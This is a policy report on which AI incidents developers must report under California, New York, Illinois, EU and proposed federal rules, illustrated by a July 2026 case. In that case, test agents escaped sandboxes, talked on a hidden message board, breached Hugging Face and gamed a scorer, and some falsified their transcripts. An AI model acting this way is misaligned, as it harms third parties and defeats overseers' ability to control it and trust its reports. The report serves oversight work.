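# Which AI development risks should be reported when no law has been broken

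## What a reporting threshold does, and why lawbreaking is a poor test

A reporting threshold is the rule that determines which events a company must disclose. Drug makers, airlines and nuclear plants have worked under such rules for decades, and the developers of the most capable AI systems have recently begun to. The rules vary widely. When a patient in an American trial of an experimental drug dies unexpectedly, and some evidence suggests the drug was the cause, the company running the trial must tell the Food and Drug Administration within seven calendar days. This applies even if every doctor followed the trial's protocol exactly. The regulation, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, also lets the company file the report while denying that the drug caused the death.

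An AI developer may not have to report an event to anyone, even if it alarms the company's own engineers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local reported that a California emergency official later told legislators the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI law.

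### Three meanings of "no law is broken"

Whether anyone broke the law is a poor test of what a company should report, because people use the phrase "no law is broken" for three different situations.

Sometimes no rule covers the conduct. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for rules on reporting serious AI incidents. Of its 105 findings, 78 were confirmed absences of a rule, and some of the other 27 were provisions that only recommend a report. Of the 44 British provisions it found across all the areas of AI governance it surveyed, two concern serious incidents. Where there is no rule, a developer can stay silent without breaking the law.

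In other cases a rule covers the developer, but the event does not trigger the reporting duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four kinds of incident in the Act require actual harm, and the other requires several contested conditions to hold at once. It concludes that the Hugging Face breach arguably fell outside all four. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI systems that escaped their developers' control, takes the same view of nearly every incident it examines, but leaves the exact legal question to others. Whether the breach violated some other law does not affect the duty to report.

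In other cases, nobody yet knows whether the conduct was lawful. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company appeared to have released such a model without them. A dispute like that can take a long time to resolve. If the duty to report depended on the outcome, the report would come only after the dispute had ended, if it came at all.

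Where there is no rule, a legislature has to write one; where the trigger is too narrow, it has to widen it; and where legality is in doubt, the duty to report must not depend on whether the law was broken. A lawbreaking test does none of this, and it has two further defects. First, it requires a conclusion that is reached only at the end of an investigation. Arnold and Llerena make a similar objection to laws under which a company must already know whether its model deceived anyone, or whether catastrophic risk has risen, before it owes a report, because the report is supposed to help answer such questions. Second, few lawyers will advise a client to file a report that is also a confession. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a review of reporting in nine American industries, finds that companies and individuals commonly name legal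 uncertainty and fear of liability among their top reasons for not reporting. The drug rule avoids this problem by stating that a report is not an admission.

### An agent that gets out and harms nobody

This section uses an imaginary case to explain its terms. A developer leaves an AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer by itself, to work on a set of hacking puzzles over a weekend. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection. On Saturday night it finds a flaw in the sandbox software, reaches the internet and tries to log in to another company's server, which rejects the password. The run ends on Sunday when its time limit expires, and an engineer reads the logs on Monday morning. The incident causes no injuries or damage.

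An event is something that happens at a particular time, such as the escape. A hazard is a condition or capability that exists beforehand and makes harm possible, such as the agent's skill at finding software flaws. In the longer version of the same paper, Wei and Heim (2025) add an intermediate stage, the "situation", in which a hazard meets an environment where it could do damage. The weekend run became a situation as soon as the developer put the agent into a sandbox with a hole in it.

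A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, usually because of something outside the system's control. The login attempt was a near miss because the password was rejected. A precursor is an event that removes some of the safeguards between normal operation and a serious accident. The escape would be a precursor even if the agent had then done nothing, because the sandbox had failed and only the engineers' monitoring remained. The distinction matters when drafting a rule because calling an event a near miss requires an account of the harm that almost followed, which a company can dispute, while calling it a precursor requires a list of safeguards and a record of which ones failed.

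A trigger is a condition that is enough by itself to create a duty to report, such as an agent gaining network access its developer meant to deny it. The recipient is whoever the report goes to: a regulator, an emergency office, an independent collector of reports, or the public.

The reporting clock is the time allowed for a report, counted from a defined moment, and the choice of moment matters as much as the number of hours. A 72-hour clock that starts with the escape runs out on Tuesday night. If it starts when the engineer reads the logs, it runs out on Thursday morning. If it starts when the company concludes that the event qualifies, nobody outside the company can tell when it runs out. The drug regulation uses two of these starting points. Its seven-day limit runs from when the company first receives the information, and its general fifteen-day limit runs from when the company decides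 that the information qualifies.

Under many official definitions, nothing reportable happened that weekend. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared current definitions and found that most of those written for policy, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, require harm to have already occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run outside government, also accepts events that nearly caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely track them. In banking, the Basel II rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes.

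### What a report is for

The right reporting threshold depends on what the reports are for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned before SB 53, advises lawmakers to state the outcome they want and derive the threshold from it. Reports can be used for urgent warnings, for learning, or for holding someone to account. Wei and Heim focus on learning and accountability, and exclude emergency response because it needs a very different design.

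Suppose the agent had got into the outside server and left a program running there. An urgent warning would have to reach someone who could stop the harm that night, who may be the server's owner, the police or an emergency office. It would have to name the systems in danger, because an anonymised warning is useless to a company under attack. The wider public can wait for the details until someone has fixed the flaw. The threshold can be narrow, covering only harm that is under way or about to happen, but the reporting deadline has to be set in hours. Arnold and Llerena expect only a small subset of the most severe incidents to need this speed. Where paperwork would slow the repair, they would accept a brief notice first and a full account later.

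Reports meant for learning need nearly the opposite arrangement. Other developers who use the same sandbox software need to know about the flaw and how the agent got through it, but not the developer's name. The threshold should be low, because most instructive events hurt nobody. The recipient should be good at analysis and unable to punish. American pilots, for example, send their confidential safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Speed matters less. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most serious incidents to 15 days for the mildest, along with liability protection or regulatory credit for firms that voluntarily report near misses.

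If the purpose is accountability, the key question about the weekend is whether someone had warned the developer about the flaw beforehand. A regulator that can demand documents and impose penalties should handle that question, and it must know whom it is dealing with. The threshold is normally high. In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, compulsory reports mostly concern deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm. Such reporting can change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms grew more careful.

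Wei and Heim observe that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. They suggest that a government with several goals may need several systems. However, the conflict is limited to punishment for the event itself, since a penalty for concealing the event encourages companies to report it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) offers European aviation law, which obliges people to report and protects them when they do, as proof that a duty to report can coexist with non-punitive treatment.

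### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim drew their framework from nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Its seven dimensions work well as a checklist for drafting a reporting rule. The right-hand column applies each to the weekend escape.

| Design choice | Options | What the drafter must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Is the aim to mend sandboxes elsewhere, or to judge this developer? |
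| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Does the duty fall on the company alone, or may the engineer or the server's owner report too? |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | The developer sees a safety failure, the server's owner an attempted intrusion. Which channel applies? |
| Level of risk | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | Does the duty begin with the agent's hacking skill, the faulty sandbox, the rejected login, or only with damage? |
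| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Does silence carry a penalty? |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | Who learns the developer's name? |
| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | Does the recipient warn other developers, publish, investigate or fine? |

Wei and Heim recommend considering a phased duty for severe incidents, with a quick first report that the company can amend as it investigates, but the checklist's seven items do not include a reporting deadline. The checklist also does not supply wording for what triggers a report. A drafter could invite reports of any possible problem, list reportable events by type, or define them by outcome, by the system's behaviour or by breach of a procedure. Breach of a procedure is the closest of these to a lawbreaking test. Wei and Heim say it is unclear which approach suits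 AI.

They are firmer about near misses, which they count as incidents alongside events that did harm. Their main reason is that near misses make up most of the evidence. In one hospital study they cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. These figures come from medicine, and Wei and Heim argue only that if AI incidents occur in similar proportions, a rule that requires reports only after an injury will miss most of what there is to learn. They also wanted a definition that applies at every stage of a model's life, since an AI system acting on its own can cause a safety incident before its developer has released it. A definition confined to released products would leave out the weekend escape. They concede that their definition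 is too broad to enact as it stands.

### The case against reporting lawful conduct

A company that has broken no law has reasonable grounds to object to reporting its own mishaps. Reports take staff time, often from the people fixing the fault, and reporting duties accumulate. In American cybersecurity, Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. A useful report on the weekend escape would also describe an unreleased model and a hole in the company's defences, information that both rivals and attackers would want. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing intellectual property leads to under-reporting. Firms that expect their reports to be used in court may also keep fewer records.

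The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. A duty to report lawbreaking is clearer than a duty to "report anything alarming", and vague duties have a poor record. When the American road-safety regulator left it unclear which documents on defects car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for the same fault it had denied. But a precise duty also fails if it exempts the wrong cases. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then kept quiet about thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. These cases are a reason to base reporting triggers on facts an engineer can check in a log, but they give no particular reason to choose illegality as the fact to check.

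Cost and secrecy are stronger objections to long public reports than to short confidential ones. Arnold and Llerena say that existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, and they argue that such a light duty can reasonably cover a wider range of events.

The main reply to the objection is that often only the developer can see the event. Arnold and Llerena describe a major gap between what AI companies and governments know about the technology, and expect it to widen as companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. *Deviant Machines* likewise complains that outside researchers can study only the misbehaviour that developers choose to publish, so nobody knows how much the public record leaves out.

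The Hugging Face case is a partial exception. KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without help, several days before OpenAI realised that one of its tests was the source. Outsiders can therefore sometimes detect an attack, though in this case the developer had to identify its source. After the imaginary weekend, the server's owner would have only one failed login in its records and no reason to investigate it. The fewer people an event hurts, the fewer outsiders are likely to notice it, and a threshold that requires injury or a broken law leaves the reporting of such events to the developer's discretion.

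## What AI laws now require developers to report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents, and bills in Congress would add a federal requirement. The existing laws differ in their deadlines and in who receives the report, but they are more alike on whether someone must be hurt before a developer has to report. New York and Illinois adopted California's list of reportable events almost word for word.

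### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires every "frontier developer" to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers" and have further duties. The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

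One reporting requirement concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer must report unauthorised access to the weights, or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results. A company that discovers a theft therefore does not have to report it under this requirement until someone has died or been injured as a result, and the company may have no way to learn what the thief did with the model.

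Another trigger is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The damage must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
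- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. On the natural reading, this trigger requires a disaster of the stated size. A developer could be asked to report a smaller harm on the theory that a catastrophic risk had partly materialised, but the Act sets no lower figure to support such a demand.

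Loss of control, which the Act does not define, is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. The injury need not be serious, so a developer must report the incident if a model escapes its control and somebody breaks a wrist as a result. Oddly, this trigger does not apply if the escaped model destroys $900 million of property but injures nobody, and that loss is also too small to count as a catastrophe.

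Deception is the only trigger that requires no harm, but it must meet several conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The trigger therefore may not cover a model that breaks out of its sandbox openly, with every step in the logs, or one that misleads an outside testing body rather than its developer. The last condition is probably the hardest to apply, because it requires judging the probability of a disaster that has not happened.

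### Fifteen days, or twenty-four hours

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The report must include the incident's date, a short plain description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later. Members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

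Under SB 53, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, about a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The event must meet one of the law's four definitions of such an incident, and all but the one covering deception require that somebody has already been harmed. A developer that finds an escaped model in a hospital's network before it has injured a patient therefore has no clear duty under SB 53 to tell anyone.

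The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated annual account of the incidents it has reviewed. The office or the Attorney General may also pass individual reports to state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

### Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

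SB 53 also requires reports that do not depend on an incident. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies in writing. The developer must also publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight.

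In the terms used earlier, these summaries report hazards, while the rest of the Act requires reports of events. The state could learn from them that a company relies heavily on an unreleased model whose behaviour worries its own staff. But the duty covers assessments, and the developer chooses the methods and thresholds in its framework. The provision does not require the summary to list escapes or other failures since the previous summary. A company that regards last month's sandbox escape as a minor engineering fault could leave it out and still write an accurate summary. The Act limits this freedom by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

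### How the bill acquired its harm requirements

The requirements for injury came late in the bill's passage. Two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), show the text before and after they were added. The July analysis describes the bill as amended on 8 July, and the September analysis describes the 5 September version, whose definition of a critical safety incident became law.

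| Event | Text of 8 July | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or theft | Reportable without harm | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
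| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property rights | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, outside an evaluation | Reportable without harm | No harm needed, but must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

In July, two triggers required no harm. The September amendment added an injury requirement to one and a risk requirement to the other. Loss of control had always required harm, and the amendment narrowed the kind of harm that counts. According to the September analysis, these changes were part of a package meant to answer the bill's opponents. The package also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and turned the internal-use assessments from public documents into confidential summaries. The Silicon Valley Leadership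 Group and the Chamber of Progress were still listed as opposed, while the developer Anthropic was among the supporters.

A less noticed change narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The July text included a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the September text includes a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If criminals direct a model step by step while it helps them shut down a power grid, the resulting deaths may fall outside the definition because the criminals were supervising the model.

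Other amendments broadened the bill. One widened the definition by lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50. In July the committee proposed the 24-hour duty. It also proposed limiting the bill to developers with more than $100 million in revenue, but the incident duty that became law has no such limit.

This reporting threshold fits poorly with the Act's stated purpose. The Act's findings describe timely incident reports as essential to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". If reports are mostly required only after an injury, they can inform authorities of ongoing risks but will miss many emerging ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

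### New York and Illinois: the same events, reported sooner

New York started with a wider definition. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required developers to report "safety incidents", including theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. An incident could qualify even if nobody was hurt, but it had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The imaginary weekend escape described earlier could have qualified as a failure of controls, though the developer would probably have disputed whether one escape during a set of hacking puzzles was evidence of a greater risk of mass harm.

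That version never took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement on 27 March 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the new text, which repeals the old article and adopts California's four triggers, including the requirements for death or injury. New York kept its faster deadline. A developer must inform a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour duty for imminent danger matches California's and has the same gap.

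New York's penalties are higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but they apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must file the same incident report, although the Act's penalty clause does not cover its failure to report.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law firm notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, again uses the four Californian triggers. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of reasonably believing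 that one of these triggers has occurred.

The audits could affect incident reporting, although they do not examine the reports directly. From 2028 a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and to follow that framework. An auditor with access to internal records could therefore find that a company had no working process for spotting incidents. The Californian and New York laws provide no comparable outside check, and the state depends largely on the company's account or on an employee who comes forward.

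California lets developers replace the three-month default for internal-use summaries with another reasonable schedule if they notify the state, while in New York and Illinois the receiving office must agree to any change. New York and Illinois also ask that office to recommend changes to the law in its periodic reports, whereas California limits such recommendations to three definitions. New York's first report is due from 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

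A 72-hour deadline is a real improvement, but only for events that qualify. Because the definitions match, a company that concludes it owes California no report will nearly always conclude the same about New York and Illinois. Under the three laws, a developer must notify three offices after an injury but has very little to report to them beforehand.

### The federal bills

The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident in the same four parts as California's law, but it drops the injury requirement for unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and for loss of control. A catastrophic risk must still cause harm to be reportable, and deception must still show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

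*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, correctly notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm, but it slightly overstates the change, since the deception trigger requires no harm under the state laws either. The bill goes further than those laws on weight access and loss of control. The commentary, whose author is not a lawyer, interprets loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. On that reading, the weekend escape would be reportable.

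The reading is plausible, but the bill's definitions do not settle it. Loss of control might begin when a model crosses a boundary its developer set, or only when the developer can no longer stop it. The weekend agent crossed the boundary on Saturday, and its run ended on schedule on Sunday. The state laves do not define the term either, but their injury requirement limits the consequences. Without that requirement, the number of reports the government receives depends on how the term is interpreted. Unauthorised access to weights could also include trivial events, such as an engineer opening a restricted folder by mistake. The bill would let the Commerce Department write rules on the form and content of reports, but it does not list defining loss of control among the department's rulemaking powers. A short definition in the statute would be safer than leaving each developer's lawyers to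 choose one.

Developers would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred. They would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This version of the emergency duty could apply before anyone is hurt, because its definition of an incident is wider. It would cover the escaped model in the hospital network if the escape counted as loss of control. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

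The bill also partly reverses the narrowing of California's definition of catastrophic risk. It counts help with biological and other weapons, as well as help with developing or releasing a cyber weapon if that help is not publicly available. A model that assists human hackers could therefore fall within the definition again.

In exchange, the bill would prohibit states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. Judged only by which events trigger a report, this would be a good trade for anyone who wants near misses reported. But it would also put the power to receive and act on reports in one federal department, and a later Congress could narrow the definition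 for the whole country, as California's legislature did for one state.

The bargain is still only a proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

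A rival proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, comes from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that it would give companies seven days from discovery to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight. For the most serious threats, the department would then have 48 hours to inform Congress. Requiring reports of attempts covers more incidents than requiring reports only of loss of control, since a model can try to evade oversight and fail. The difficulty then lies in judging from a log whether the model was attempting evasion or had made a mistake.

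### The European Union's serious incidents

European law starts from outcomes. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
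- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is much wider than the American state definitions in one respect. A single death is enough, even without a loss of control or a catastrophe, and an indirect cause counts. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the patient's injury can be a serious incident. Serious property damage also counts, even if it is below $1 billion. But the definition only covers incidents that have led to one of the four results. The weekend escape led to none of them. On the Act's wording alone, many thefts of model weights would also fall outside the definition before anybody had used the weights.

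The fundamental-rights category is also the clearest example in these laws of a reporting duty triggered by lawbreaking. A hiring system that unlawfully discriminates can cause a reportable incident, but a dangerous escape that infringes nobody's rights cannot qualify under this category. The category is useful because discrimination may cause no physical injury to report. Its drawback, as with any test based on lawbreaking, is that the duty to report doesn't arise until someone reaches a legal conclusion.

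Article 55 contains the relevant duty for frontier models. It applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. These providers must track and document serious incidents. They must also report relevant information about the incidents and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay", to the European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025.

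Article 73, a separate provision, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Reports go to national market surveillance authorities, generally within 15 days, but within 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on this provision by August 2025, and the Commission published a draft for consultation that September. The draft covers the duty on high-risk systems, so it helps model developers at most indirectly, by interpreting a definition that also applies to their own reporting duty.

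The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the deadlines that Article 55 lacks. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. A provider that stays out still has to comply with Article 55, but must show by other means that it does. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories send an initial report within a period that depends on the outcome:

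| Outcome in which the model was involved | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the outcome. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory updates its report at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolution. Wei and Heim recommend considering this kind of phased reporting for severe incidents.

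The five-day class comes closest in the European scheme to requiring a report without harm. It includes the exfiltration of weights by an outsider or by the model itself, even if no injury follows. A signatory that follows the Code would report a theft of weights within five days. But the Code exists to help providers comply with the Act, and cybersecurity breaches are not among the four results that make an incident serious under the Act, so a provider that had not signed could argue that the theft was not yet a serious incident.

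The Code sets no separate class or deadline for near misses. It covers them only through reports of serious incidents, in which the developer is to describe connected patterns from its monitoring, and these can include data on near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn of ten escapes only after an eleventh has hurt someone.

### The instruments compared

The table lists the duties to report incidents, with a separate row for the recurring American summaries of risk from internal use. The two federal bills are not law.

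| Instrument | Trigger | Harm required | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Access to weights; loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer | Death or bodily injury for weights and loss of control; catastrophic harm on the natural reading; none for deception, which must show increased catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority for the 24-hour notice |
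| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable public authority for the 24-hour notice |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; a suitable public authority for the 24-hour notice |
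| State internal-use summaries | A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | None | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The state office that receives incident reports; in Illinois, the emergency management agency |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Same four headings as SB 53 | None for weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; none for deception, which must show increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; law enforcement for the 24-hour notice |
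| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Certain dangerous incidents, including attempts to evade human oversight | None for attempts to evade oversight | 7 days | Department of Commerce |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | One of the Act's four results, including a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incident, with a separate class for cybersecurity breaches | A listed outcome; exfiltration of weights is listed without a further injury | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

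## How those laws handled the AI incidents of 2026

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act were both in force when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI reported the breach to the European Commission's AI Office, but California concluded that the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

### The breach of Hugging Face, day by day

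OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) gives the fullest public chronology. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models not intended for release. It had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from each other, but some found ways around both restrictions. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal software service, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. A team inside OpenAI noticed this kind of behaviour in late May. In early July the agents' activity brought the service down, but the leaders handling the outage did not know that the agents had been using it as a message board. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing its models' hacking skills.

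By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and were online again. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They then gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

Hugging Face, the victim, went public first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July.

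Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, then spent six days at OpenAI with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack (Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

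The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, and they wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But they looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and left out the earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own network and the quality of OpenAI's response. An authority judging the company's conduct would want to know about all three.

No AI law required any of these publications. OpenAI also voluntarily published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* on 20 July 2026. It described new kinds of failure that had led the company to pause access to an internal model built for long tasks.

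### California's triggers applied to the facts

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's conclusion. That conclusion is hard to dispute on three of the four triggers and less certain on the fourth.

The trigger for access to model weights is not met because nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. OpenAI's August account also does not describe a theft of weights.

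The breach does not qualify as harm from a catastrophic risk because it caused no deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The agents' conduct, however, closely fits the statutory definition, which covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control.

Loss of control is the most natural description of the event, but that trigger was not met, for the same reason as the weights trigger. This was probably because the September 2025 amendment removed damage to money or property rights from the trigger. Hugging Face would have had little trouble showing a financial loss, since it had to rebuild compromised servers, replace credentials and work with outside forensic specialists.

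Deception of the developer is the one trigger that needs no harm. Arnold and Llerena found its conditions uncertain at every step:

- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information after getting around its restrictions. They may also simply have used every means available, without trying to hide it.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** This condition is arguably met. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
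- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because an incident with limited costs and no injuries is a long way from a mass-casualty event.

The August findings strengthen the case for deception. Redwood Research reports that roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small-scale falsification of the record of what the agent had done. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. However, in the cases the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that a test scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.

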